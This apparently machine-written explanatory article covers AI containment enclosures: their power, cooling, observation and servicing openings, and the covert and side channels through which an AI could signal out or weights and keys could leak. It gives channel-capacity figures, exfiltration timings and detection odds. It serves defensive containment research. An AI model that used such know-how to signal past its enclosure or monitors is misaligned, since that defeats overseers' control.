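# Power, cooling, observation and maintenance: the openings every AI enclosure must have

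## What an AI enclosure is and where the idea comes from

An AI enclosure is a physical boundary around the computer that runs an AI system, together with everything inside that boundary. It can be a shielded cabinet, a locked room or a whole building, and its builders want information to cross only along paths they chose. The computer needs electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, which must be removed. People have to watch what the system does and eventually replace failed parts such as fans or disks. Meeting each of these needs requires an opening, a place where energy, matter, people or signals must cross the boundary for the system to run and be used.

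Researchers usually want an enclosure for testing an AI. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) starts from the theory that an AI with human-level ability at most mental tasks would adopt the sub-goals of staying in operation, improving itself and gathering resources, almost whatever its main goal was. Such a system might falsify its own safety tests, leave dormant copies of itself in the firmware of nearby devices, or break into computers on the internet. Researchers have to run a system to find out whether it behaves this way, so they need barriers that hold during the test.

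Babcock and colleagues treat containment as a temporary tool for developing systems with more robust safety properties, such as learning what people value or accepting correction from their makers. They assume developers will not get these properties right the first time. They also cite the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement impractical in the long run.

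### Lampson's confinement problem

The engineering question is older than the worry about AI. In 1973 Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, published a short note on what he called the confinement problem. The problem is how a customer can give private data to somebody else's program, such as one that calculates taxes, and be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner.

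Lampson listed ways a program could leak a customer's data. It might keep a copy, write the data to a file, or hide a few digits in the bill it sends the customer. It might also vary its workload so that another program on the same computer could read a message from the slowdowns. Access rules for files and mail don't prevent this, because nobody designed the workload to carry messages. Lampson thought a supervisor program could mask such effects completely, though this might take a lot of resources. For customers willing to accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much could get out. Designers of physical enclosures face much the same choice between blocking leaks completely and limiting them.

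His distinction carries over to hardware. An intended channel is a path built to carry information, such as a screen, a log file or the letterbox in a front door. An unintended channel is something built for another purpose that also carries information. For example, a house's electricity meter is there for billing, but anyone who reads it every day can tell when the family is on holiday.

Engineers call such a path a side channel when it leaks information by accident, as the meter does here. They call it a covert channel when the sender uses it on purpose, as when a tenant switches the oven on and off in a pattern for an accomplice watching the meter. The same wire can serve as either, so a designer who fears the AI system itself has to plan for deliberate signalling.

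### Bits and decibels

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a bit rate is the number of bits that pass each second. A lamp in a window that can switch on or off once a second carries at most one bit per second. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, is 16,000 bits, so the lamp would take about four and a half hours to send it. A home internet connection of 100 million bits per second could send it in under a thousandth of a second. For an enclosure, the slow rate matters as much as the fast one because a computer may run unattended for weeks.

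The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. It depends on how fast the signal can change and how clearly the receiver can pick it out. Engineers express that clarity as the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power at the receiver. They usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 20 dB is a factor of a hundred, 30 dB is a factor of a thousand, and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two.

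Conversation measures about 60 dB and a whisper about 30 dB, so conversation has about a thousand times the sound power. A door that weakens sound by 30 dB makes conversation as quiet as a whisper to a listener in the corridor. Decibel values can also be negative when they compare a signal with noise. At minus 20 dB, the signal has a hundredth of the noise's power, and a patient listener may still recover a slow message from it.

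That last point is why a designer needs a leakage limit, the most bits per second, or per visit, that the designer will accept crossing the boundary unintentionally. A leak that works on stock hardware, meaning equipment as delivered with no hidden transmitter or receiver added, is more serious than one that needs a planted device.

### Boxing an AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied Lampson's confinement problem to AI in 2012. According to Babcock and colleagues, he defined the problem for AI, sorted levels of communication by how much information they share, and proposed a protocol meant to remove hidden messages from what the system writes. He also introduced the idea of "safe questions" to ask the system. Much of this work concerns intended channels of communication, particularly the risk that the AI talks its keeper into something.

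The 2017 guidelines deal with the container itself, mainly its software. Their three authors looked up the security records of the common sandboxing and virtualization products, which isolate one piece of software from the rest of a computer. Every major product they checked had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think that any of these products could contain an intelligence greater than a human's.

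One response is an air gap, which means that the enclosed computer has no network link to the outside. An example is a laptop with no wireless hardware or network cable, whose files come and go on a memory stick. Where logs must leave continuously, a common compromise is a data diode, a link that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Babcock and colleagues accept that an air gap is feasible in a laboratory, but point out that it does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring equipment, or the hardware from lasting modification. A more basic limit is that an air gap leaves the power cable in place.

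### Cohen's sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) contains the most detailed proposal for a room that closes the other paths as well. The paper describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an algorithm that works in episodes. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator answers with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator asks for the door to open, the episode ends before it opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

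BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. That reward is fixed before any of its actions can affect the outside world, so BoMAI gains nothing by seeking power there. The algorithm requires far too much computation to run on any real computer, but its designers hope that practical successors can use the same arrangement.

The argument fails if information can leave while the door is shut, because outside events could then feed back into the reward before the episode is over. A tight room is therefore a requirement on whoever builds it, and in an appendix Cohen and colleagues set out how they would meet it. From the inside outwards, the layers are:

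1. a glass box, which holds the operator and the operator's clothes;
2. a near-vacuum;
3. a concrete box, whose inner wall holds the computer, the screen and a set of lasers with their detectors;
4. another near-vacuum;
5. another concrete box, with a Faraday cage around it (a shell of conducting metal that blocks radio waves).

Airtight doors lead through every layer. The operator reads the screen through the glass and across the inner vacuum but cannot touch the machine. Instead of using a keyboard, the operator types by reaching up and blocking laser beams that pass through the glass box. In an early sketch, Cohen imagined a few dozen beams in a row, with the operator blocking two at once for each key. He thought this could turn out rather like an ordinary keyboard.

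Pressure sensors monitor both vacuums. If the pressure rises in either, the system erases the computer's memory, and explosives destroy the whole structure and kill the operator. Cohen and colleagues rate this hazard well below that of coal mining or space flight. Another beam serves as the exit button. Blocking it ends the episode, disarms the explosives, lets air into the vacuums and unlocks the doors.

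Unless the whole apparatus is in orbit, the glass box also needs a solid support, which can carry vibrations. The design splits that support in two. The part next to the glass damps vibrations, and the part next to the concrete adds random ones, strong enough to keep leakage below a limit of X bits per episode. The design does not specify X. Measurements would be needed to show whether the glass, vacuum, concrete and metal each stop what they should, and the appendix contains none.

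The design assumes that information travels through space only as matter waves such as sound, packets of matter, light (including radio), or gravitational waves. It also assumes that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with bare hands and clothing, or control the emission of any particles that pass through glass. The operator therefore has a limited amount of energy to signal with, and an engineer who knows that amount can calculate how much damping and noise will drown out the signal. The appendix guards against signals sent by the operator, whom the AI may have persuaded to carry a message. It does not make the same calculation for the computer, which draws more power than a person gives off.

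### The objection about power and cooling

Cohen first described the room in 2019, in a public discussion of a draft of the paper. A commenter there pointed out that the box would contain useful tools besides a human body and some clothes: the computer, its power supply, the input and output equipment, and whatever cools the room and keeps the air fresh. Any of these that stood outside the room would offer a side channel, and burying them in concrete would not help unless they also lay within the vacuums.

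In reply, Cohen proposed putting everything inside. The computer and its power supply sit in the wall of the inner concrete box, so one vacuum separates them from the operator and another separates them from the world. The operator enters input by blocking lasers and reads output from a screen behind glass. Cohen would allow an oxygen tank for air, but nothing cools the room "except maybe some ice on the floor". He argued that the computer can move matter only inside itself. The sound and light it gives off should stop at the outer vacuum and the Faraday cage, and a cap on its power draw would limit how much noise the builders need to add.

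This answer works well for input and output, since neither path leaves the inner layers during an episode, but it is weaker on power, cooling and air. A power supply in the wall needs either a battery, which runs down, or a cable, which crosses the outer vacuum and the metal cage and reopens the side channel. A cap limits the size of any signal in the power draw, but a computer can still vary its draw below the cap. Ice absorbs heat only until it has melted and warmed up. An oxygen tank does not remove the carbon dioxide the operator breathes out.

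All of this might be enough for an episode of a few hours with one modest machine, which is roughly what Cohen had in mind. The published appendix includes no power supply, cooling or air. The commenter also would not have trusted any such box with a superintelligent AI, however well its builders handled the utilities.

### Two worked cases

How far "put everything inside" can go depends on the size of the machine, so we consider two sizes. The small case is a sealed room containing one person, who gives off 100 W of body heat, and one computer drawing 400 W, about what a desktop workstation with a single graphics card uses under load. Together they produce 500 W of heat, less than a small electric heater. This setup is close to Cohen's room.

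The rack case is one liquid-cooled rack that draws about 130 kW and holds 72 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is one such rack, typically rated at about 120 to 132 kW. Later racks with the same number of accelerators draw more, so 130 kW is a moderate figure, and anyone specifying an enclosure for new hardware should check the maker's data sheet.

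Over an eight-hour session, the person and the workstation together release 4 kilowatt-hours of heat. The rack releases 1,040 kilowatt-hours, 260 times as much and roughly equal to the electricity an average American home uses in five weeks. At the smaller scale, batteries in the wall could conceivably supply the power and ice on the floor could absorb the heat. A rack in continuous service needs a heavy power feed and a steady flow of coolant, and the cables and pipes have to pass through every layer that Cohen drew.

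## Why none of the four needs can be designed away

If a builder could remove one of the openings, nobody would have to filter it, inspect it or count it against the leakage limit. Engineers and physicists have proposed ways to avoid each of the four needs, and some of them work for a while.

### Energy

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for some steps of computing, but the minimum is tiny. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Erasure forces a memory that could have been in either of two states into one of them. That lowers the memory's entropy, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. The least heat Q that this allows is

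Q = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature it comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A 400 W workstation running at Landauer's bound could erase more than 10²³ bits every second.

*Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) models memory built in CMOS, the technology of nearly all current chips, and finds that erasing a bit takes far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Much of the excess is heat from discharging the capacitors that hold the bits. As a rough illustration, a 10-femtofarad capacitor charged to one volt, about the scale of a memory cell, stores 1.7 million times that minimum.

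Erasing memory more slowly saves energy only up to a point. The bound assumes an infinitely slow process, and *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) notes that any erasure in finite time takes more energy. In the experiment in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), an ordinary type of memory cell had effectively unlimited time and still used more energy than the bound. According to the experimenters, this is because such a cell cannot start from thermal equilibrium, which the ideal process requires.

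Reversible computing is the exception in theory. Landauer's minimum energy loss applies when information is lost, and an ordinary logic gate loses some at every step. For example, when an AND gate outputs 0, the output doesn't show which of three possible input pairs it received. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to convert any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a reversible one that computes the same function. The reversible machine records each step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to undo the record without erasing anything. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) reports some progress towards building reversible devices, but today's AI accelerators do not work this way. Even a perfect reversible computer would need blank memory for each new answer, and erasing old answers to make room would dissipate energy again.

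Some physicists dispute Landauer's principle. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, includes the objection that a step that loses information could in theory run without the heat the principle requires. It also describes a scheme that erases memory by using up angular momentum instead of energy, with the angular momentum coming from a reservoir of spins. That scheme would only change what has to be delivered to an enclosure, because somebody would eventually have to refresh the reservoir.

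No law of physics requires a power cable. A workstation a million times more efficient would draw 0.4 milliwatts, and one large torch battery could run it for about five years. But nobody can buy such a machine, and a laboratory that had one would probably use it to run a much larger model.

With present hardware, a battery inside the enclosure can replace the power cable only until it runs flat. A complete lithium-ion pack stores roughly 150 watt-hours per kilogram, so the workstation needs 64 kg of battery for one day and nearly two tonnes for thirty days. The rack needs about 21 tonnes for a single day. Someone must still open the enclosure on a schedule to exchange or recharge the battery.

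A nuclear battery lasts far longer. The generator on NASA's Perseverance rover makes about 110 W of electricity from decaying plutonium and can run for over a decade. Four of them could power the workstation, but each gives off about 2,000 W of heat. The enclosure would then have to shed about 8,000 W of heat to run a 400 W computer.

### Heat

Energy that enters an enclosure must either leave it or build up inside:

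power in = heat out + rate at which the inside stores energy

Light, sound, radio waves and data carry away too little energy to matter here. A builder can seal a room thermally for a time because the room itself stores heat. In a room of 3 by 4 by 2.5 metres with 10 cm of concrete on every side and perfect insulation outside that, the concrete absorbs about 12 million joules for each degree it warms. The small case, at 500 W, would heat it by less than 4 °C a day, which is tolerable for several days, but the rack would heat it by 39 °C an hour.

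Cohen suggested ice, which stores heat more compactly. Melting a kilogram absorbs 334,000 joules, so an eight-hour session in the small case would melt about 43 kg. The rack would melt 11 tonnes in the same time.

Another approach lets the heat out through a solid wall, with no hole for air or water. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes tamper-proof housings for AI accelerators, so that countries could check whether others were keeping to agreements on AI. It calculates that a chip giving off 700 W through 2 cm of copper would run about 42 °C hotter than the outer face. If something held the outer face at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 62 °C, which is well within what a chip can tolerate. The calculation covers only a single chip. The wall blocks matter but still lets out heat, which rises and falls with the chip's workload.

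When the change in stored heat is small, average heat out nearly equals average power in, so either can be used to estimate the other. A 15 kg workstation in a light metal box stores about 10,000 joules for each degree it warms. If its temperature stays within a 10-degree band, average heat out can differ from average power in by at most 28 W over an hour, and by little more than 1 W over a day. Someone who measures the temperature and flow of the cooling air can therefore learn the day's electricity use almost as well as by reading the meter. In the small case, the operator's body heat adds about 100 W, which the observer can mostly subtract.

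Slow changes in workload appear in both the power cable and the coolant, so an audit should count them as one signal that can be read in either place. Hiding them in only one place achieves little. For example, a battery that charges at a steady rate can hide an hour's burst of work from anyone watching the cable, but the heat from that burst still leaves in the coolant. The equality does not apply to fast signals, because current can change thousands of times a second, while the machine's mass smooths out the heat before it leaves.

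### Observation

If nobody ever reads a computer's screen, nothing leaks through it, but the computer is also useless. Its builders cannot tell whether the AI system is behaving well or has crashed.

The best attempt at avoiding observation uses another machine inside the enclosure to do the observing. Petrie and colleagues would put a trusted processor next to each accelerator to check its work and release only a short, signed claim. In their example, the processor reduces a full account of a model's training to the statement that it used less than a certain amount of computation. An enclosure could use the same method to report only whether a test passed.

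A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit if it always comes at the same time. If the AI system can influence the second within an hour at which the verdict appears, the timing can carry nearly 12 more bits, because there are 3,600 seconds to choose from. The operator also has to choose the question before the run starts, and a bare "fail" doesn't show what went wrong, so the method suits routine checks better than a first look at an unfamiliar system.

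Cohen's sealed-in operator keeps this opening shut during an episode, but eventually walks out with whatever they remember.

### Servicing

A builder can avoid repairs by sealing spare parts inside the enclosure. From 2018 to 2020 Microsoft ran a container of servers on the seabed off Orkney without opening it, which is strong evidence that ordinary servers can go two years without a technician. The container still had a cable to the shore for power and data, and it gave off its heat to the sea, so sealing it dealt only with maintenance.

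Sp(are) parts delay the first maintenance visit but do not remove the need for one. If failures arrive at a steady rate, eight idle accelerators would delay the first shortage until the ninth failure, which takes about nine times as long to arrive as the first. Pumps, power supplies and coolant seals need their own spares, and a leak may damage several parts at once. Petrie and colleagues warn that graphics processors fail often, and that securely repairing a housing with several inside could be very complicated. They also note that if the battery for the tamper sensors will need replacing, a designer may prefer to put it outside the housing.

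The alternative to maintenance is to throw the unit away when it can no longer do its job. This is reasonable for one workstation but expensive for a rack that may have 71 working accelerators left.

### The nearest real case: hardware security modules

Banks and governments already use sealed computers called hardware security modules, which store and compute with secret encryption keys. The US standard for these devices, FIPS 140, grades them from Level 1 to Level 4, the most secure. Its second revision, FIPS 140-2, came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2001). Petrie and colleagues found Level 4 devices on sale from IBM and Private Machines in 2024.

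FIPS 140-2 names four interfaces: data input, data output, control input and status output. External power must enter through a power port, but a module that runs entirely on an internal source, such as a battery, doesn't need one. Every module must also be able to show its status. So even a device built to keep secrets needs energy and some form of observation.

If a design lets people reach the inside for maintenance, the module must erase all unencrypted secret keys and other critical security data when somebody uses that access. At Level 1, the operator may do this by following a procedure. At Level 3 and above, circuitry must do it immediately when a door is opened or a cover is removed.

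FIPS 140-2 covers cooling in less detail. It lists no interface for heat, and mentions ventilation holes only as places where somebody might insert a probe. At Level 3 the holes must prevent this, for instance with a 90-degree bend, but warm air could still carry a signal out. The standard also sets no tests for defences against power analysis, in which an attacker works out keys from changes in a module's electricity use. The manufacturer only has to document any defences it has built in.

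The replacement, FIPS 140-3, appeared as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, instead of stating them itself. NIST describes the major changes as limited to new "non-invasive" requirements, which concern attacks that read a module from outside without opening it. atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020), from a company that specialises in information security, gives a much longer list. Several of its items concern openings:

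- Modules gain a control output interface for sending commands to other modules.
- Protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature now starts at Level 3 instead of Level 4, where protection is now compulsory.
- The duty to erase covers all unprotected security data, including public data, and from Level 2 the module must indicate when erasure is complete.
- Manufacturers must document how to destroy a Level 3 or Level 4 module securely at the end of its life.

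The list includes no change to the power port. Buyers should check which version a certificate refers to, because the remaining FIPS 140-2 validations become historical on 21 September 2026, according to Secure Controls Framework's *What is FIPS 140-3 and how does it replace FIPS 140-2?* The international standard is also now in its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), though NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* web page, updated in November 2025, still refers to the 2012 edition.

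A certificate of either kind would not be enough for an AI enclosure. FIPS 140 protects secrets inside a module from attackers outside it, whereas an AI enclosure also has to contain a program that may be signalling on purpose. The standard sets no limit, in bits per second, on such signalling. Its rule of erasing everything before the door opens is still worth borrowing, as long as the erasure covers the firmware, where Babcock and colleagues feared an AI might leave a copy of itself.

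### What a designer can trade

The options differ with the need and the size of the machine.

| Need | Open only at intervals | Narrow the opening | Accept a shorter life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Small case: yes, with batteries. Rack: impractical | Yes, by steadying the power draw | Yes, stop when the battery is flat |
| Heat | Small case: yes, after a few days. Rack: under an hour | Yes, by steadying the heat output | Yes, stop when the inside is too warm |
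| Observation | Yes, read results only at the end | Yes, down to one yes-or-no answer per run | No, even a short run must produce a result |
| Servicing | Yes, with spare parts | Yes, by erasing everything before opening | Yes, discard the unit when the spares run out |

A fully closed session can last only until one of the needs can no longer be met. In the small case, the limit is probably the operator's air. A person at rest in a closed room of 30 cubic metres raises the carbon dioxide to 0.5 per cent, a common workplace limit, in about eight hours. By then, the concrete would be only about a degree warmer than when the door closed.

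## Setting a leakage limit: how many bits matter

A designer has to set the leakage limit before choosing equipment, because the limit determines how good the equipment must be. A filter that limits leakage through a power cable to 100 bits per second may be enough protection for the weights of a large model, the billions of numbers that training produced, but it is useless for protecting a password.

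The calculation starts from whatever would do the most harm by leaving. If it is M bits long and must stay inside for a time T, then

leakage limit = M / T

For example, an encryption key of 256 bits that must stay secret through a thirty-day run needs a limit of about 0.0001 bits per second. The same sum turned round gives the time a secret takes to leave at a given rate:

| What leaves | Size in bits | At 1 bit/s | At 1 kbit/s | At 5 kbit/s |
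|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Page of text (2,000 characters) | 16,000 | 4.4 hours | 16 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits each | 560 billion | 18,000 years | 18 years | 3.5 years |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model, 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 250 years | 51 years |

The key needs a safety margin, since a thief who has 200 of the 256 bits can find the other 56 by trying every combination. Part of a model is worth much less than the whole, but a thief can compress the model before sending it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per weight, which they count as 16-fold compression. After further training to repair the damage, it scored only 1.6 per cent lower on MMLU, a broad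 multiple-choice exam. At 1.15 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model would take six months to send at 5 kbit/s.

Brown and colleagues think a model of that size might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, which would cut the time to 16 days. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test a recovered model. Six months is the safer figure to plan with, although it applies a result from a small model to one nearly fifty times larger.

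*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, uses the same reasoning. It would require a hardware limiter on the link out of the area that holds the weights. The cap would depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker, so that theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. The draft gives no figure. For theft to take ten years, assuming 1.15 bits per weight, the cap would be about 255 bit/s for the 70-billion-parameter model and 3,600 bit/s for the trillion-parameter one.

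This works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only the intended link. In an enclosure, any information that escapes through the power cable or the coolant has to fit under the same total.

### From bits per second to decibels

Makers of filters and shields quote decibels. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, which the mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s, connects the two:

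C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

- C is the capacity in bits per second.
- B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the range of frequencies the signal can use. It sets how many separate pulses a sender can fit into a second.
- S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number, not in decibels. It sets how many different strengths of pulse the receiver can tell apart.
- The logarithm to base 2 turns that number of strengths into bits.

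When signal and noise are equally strong, S/N is 1 and the channel carries one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth. A band of 10,000 Hz would then carry 10,000 bit/s.

Designers usually start with a capacity limit and work back to the signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) it requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives two examples in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). One holds capacity to 1 per cent of bandwidth, so log₂(1 + S/N) must equal 0.01. S/N is then 2^0.01 − 1, or about 0.007 (−22 dB), which means the noise must be 144 times as strong as the signal.

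The other case is a band of 1 GHz, a billion hertz, that may carry no more than 1 kbit/s. Capacity can be at most a millionth of bandwidth, so S/N can be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, which is about 0.0000007, or about −62 dB.

A decibel of filtering reduces capacity by a larger fraction when the signal is already weak. Lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 dB to 10 dB only halves the capacity, from 6.7 to 3.5 bits per second for each hertz, while lowering it from −20 dB to −30 dB cuts the capacity by a factor of ten. If a builder adds one layer of shielding and measures little improvement, the signal may still be too strong for one layer to make much difference.

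When a signal is far weaker than the noise, using a wider band also adds almost no capacity, because a wider band lets in more noise. As MIRI notes, capacity then depends only on the total signal power and the noise per hertz. A designer who doesn't know what frequency a sender would choose can therefore still calculate a bound from a cap on the sender's power.

The theorem gives an upper limit that real equipment never reaches. The simple form above assumes random noise spread evenly across the band. If the noise is weaker at some frequencies, a sender can exploit them, so the designer has to add up the capacity frequency by frequency.

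Older security documents can mislead readers because they often use "bandwidth" for capacity in bits per second. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) objected to this usage in *Covert Channels*, a US Naval Research Laboratory paper, because bandwidth is only one of the things that determine capacity.

### The Orange Book's rates

The best-known official figures come from the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book from the colour of its cover. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* concerns programs that share a computer and have different security clearances. It sorts covert channels by rate:

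| Rate | The Orange Book's view |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bit/s | High. A computer with such a channel hardly deserves to be called secure |
| Below 1 bit/s | Acceptable in most applications |
| Above 0.1 bit/s | The system should be able to record use of the channel, wherever possible |

The 100 bit/s figure came from the approximate speed of many computer terminals at the time. The 1 bit/s figure was a compromise with performance, because slow channels were so deeply built into shared computers that removing them would have made the machines much slower.

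A later guide to covert channels in *The Rainbow Books*, the US government's series of manuals on computer security, concedes that no specific policy justifies the lower two figures. It argues that the limit has to come from an analysis of the threat. In one of its two examples, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite pictures of crops, each of about 2 million bits. The guide considers a covert channel of 10,000 bit/s acceptable there, because it would leak 18 pictures an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and a long theft would probably show up in the records.

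The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. Even at 0.1 bit/s, a key would leak in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests 0.002 bit/s. The two limits differ by a factor of five million, although the same official figures would have applied to both.

The Orange Book also applies its limit to each channel separately. A system with a hundred channels, each just under 1 bit/s, would pass even though together they could carry nearly 100 bit/s. A sender could use several of an enclosure's openings at once, so the enclosure's limit should apply to their combined rate.

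### The case for tolerating kilobits

MIRI would accept a few kilobits per second, thousands of times the Orange Book's acceptable rate, because its concern is hidden computing work. The study considers a treaty on AI in which one state owns a data centre and inspectors monitor its network cables, for instance to check that nobody is training an undeclared model. To train one secretly, the owner would have to move a lot of data without using the monitored cables.

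When several groups of machines train one model together, each group usually works on its own share of the data, and the groups exchange corrections to the weights after every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 8 bits per correction, a single exchange is as large as the model and would take 3.5 years at 5 kbit/s. MIRI therefore calls such rates useless for this kind of training, and "borderline useless" for secretly running a model across several sites, especially if inspectors also wipe the machines' memory periodically.

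Tolerating this much leakage makes the defences far cheaper. MIRI expects the parts to cost less than 1 per cent as much as the computers they guard, but the estimate comes from three weeks of research and nobody has built a prototype.

The argument holds only if training continues to need heavy traffic. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread training over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, though those centres would have links far faster than 5 kbit/s. But if developers cut the traffic a thousandfold, the 3.5-year exchange would take 31 hours, which a patient state might tolerate. Anyone who adopts MIRI's figure should recheck it as training methods change.

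At 5 kbit/s, a channel can also carry 27,000 pages of text a day. A limit of a few kilobits per second would therefore do little to restrict what an AI system might tell somebody, if that is the laboratory's concern.

### The case for counting every bit

Some secrets are so short that the leakage rate hardly matters. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, a study of covert channels, distinguishes fixed-source systems, where leaking a small, fixed amount of information breaks security, from continuous-source systems, where security breaks only if information leaks continuously at a high enough rate. MIRI's data centre is a continuous-source system, while an enclosure around an AI that might send a message to an accomplice is a fixed-source system.

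A leak of even a few hundred bits can matter. If an outsider has already copied a model's encrypted weights from a backup, the 256-bit key is as useful to them as all 560 billion bits of the weights. A 40-character instruction takes 320 bits. If the sender and receiver agreed on a code beforehand, one or two bits are enough. In 1775, one or two lanterns in the steeple of Boston's Old North Church signaled which way the British troops were coming.

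Capacity can be a misleading measure here because it describes long messages. Moskowitz and Kang show this with an imaginary noiseless channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. If the first bit takes 1 second (they count in abstract ticks), a 4-bit message gets through perfectly in 15 seconds and a 20-bit message in 12 days. Yet the channel's capacity is exactly zero, because the average rate shrinks towards zero as the message gets longer. A channel that delivers 100 bits in its first second and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

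One proposal adds a "small message criterion" to the limit, in which the designer states how many bits may leak, in what time, and with what accuracy. Accuracy matters because a garbled picture may still be useful, while a key with a few dozen unknown errors is not. The criterion also suits leaks from an enclosure that happen all at once. A technician who carries out a one-terabyte disk removes 8 trillion bits, enough for a whole trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, and an average in bits per second would be a poor measure of that visit.

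For the small case, keeping a 256-bit key inside for an eight-hour session requires a limit of about 0.009 bit/s. For the rack case, a thirty-day run lowers the limit to 0.0001 bit/s. If the rack's owner only wanted to keep trillion-parameter weights inside for ten years, the limit would be 3,600 bit/s, about 37 million times higher. Where the signal is already far below the noise, meeting the lower limit instead of the higher one takes about 76 dB more shielding, filtering or added noise at every opening. Few owners will want to pay for this unless they have a specific short secret to protect.

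### Who is sending, and who is listening

How close a channel could come to its maximum rate depends on the equipment inside the enclosure. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips transmitted 100,000 bit/s through 15 cm of concrete, and 300,000 bit/s at very close range. A continuous steel sheet one millimetre thick would absorb almost all of such a signal. Software alone has sent about 1,000 bit/s over a power line, while a hidden modem could send several million. Power filters reduce both rates.

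If the hardware is stock, the designer can run demanding test programs, measure the strongest signal the machine gives off, and add a margin. If the hardware may contain hidden transmitters, measurement proves little because they may not transmit during the test. The designer then has to calculate the strongest signal they could send from the power available to them.

MIRI has to assume hidden transmitters because the suspect in its study is a state that owns the building and may have altered the servers. An AI system normally controls only software, so it would need a human accomplice or a dishonest supplier to put a modem in its power supply. A laboratory that buys its computers through ordinary channels and inspects them before sealing the enclosure has good reason to plan for unmodified hardware.

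A leak also needs a receiver. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that using a covert channel may take two Trojan horses (programs with a hidden purpose), one to feed data into the channel and another to reconstruct it. If the channel is noisy, they also need an error-correcting code. For an enclosure, the receiver could be a person with an instrument, or software in an outside device such as a power meter or a cooling controller.

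A designer who relaxes the limit because nobody seems to be listening has to control the building's records as well as the people nearby, since somebody could decode a log a year later. Suppose a meter logs the electricity used every 15 minutes, and someone reading the log can tell apart 1,024 levels. Each reading then carries at most 10 bits, so a 256-bit key would fit into 26 readings, or six and a half hours of the log.

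### Getting caught

MIRI also tolerates some leakage because it assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one who will cheat only if the risk of detection is low. A state that has signed a treaty might fit this description, because it could lose the agreement if it were caught even once. Inspectors can therefore succeed by catching one attempt, even if they miss many others.

Brown and colleagues put a number on this for the theft of weights over a network. If defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability

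(1 − p)^T

Detection protects weights much better than keys. With a 1 per cent chance of detection per day, an attempt to send the uncompressed 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kbit/s has about two chances in a million of succeeding. The chance rises to about 15 per cent if the model is compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, and to 85 per cent at 0.1 bits. A 256-bit key could be sent at 1 bit/s in four minutes, almost certainly unnoticed.

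The formula treats each day's chance of detection as independent, which overstates the defenders' overall chance of detecting a signal. A monitor that misses a signal on Monday because the signal is too faint will probably miss it on Tuesday too.

The assumption about being caught is weaker still for an AI system. A state that is caught faces consequences such as sanctions or the end of the treaty, but an AI system that expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it anyway may have little to lose by trying. A developer who stops one run will often start another, perhaps with a similar model that tries the same thing. MIRI also suggests deterring states by keeping the sensors' sensitivity secret, but this would work on an AI only if it knew about the sensors and cared about the outcome. Some AI systems might, but a designer can't be sure of this in advance.

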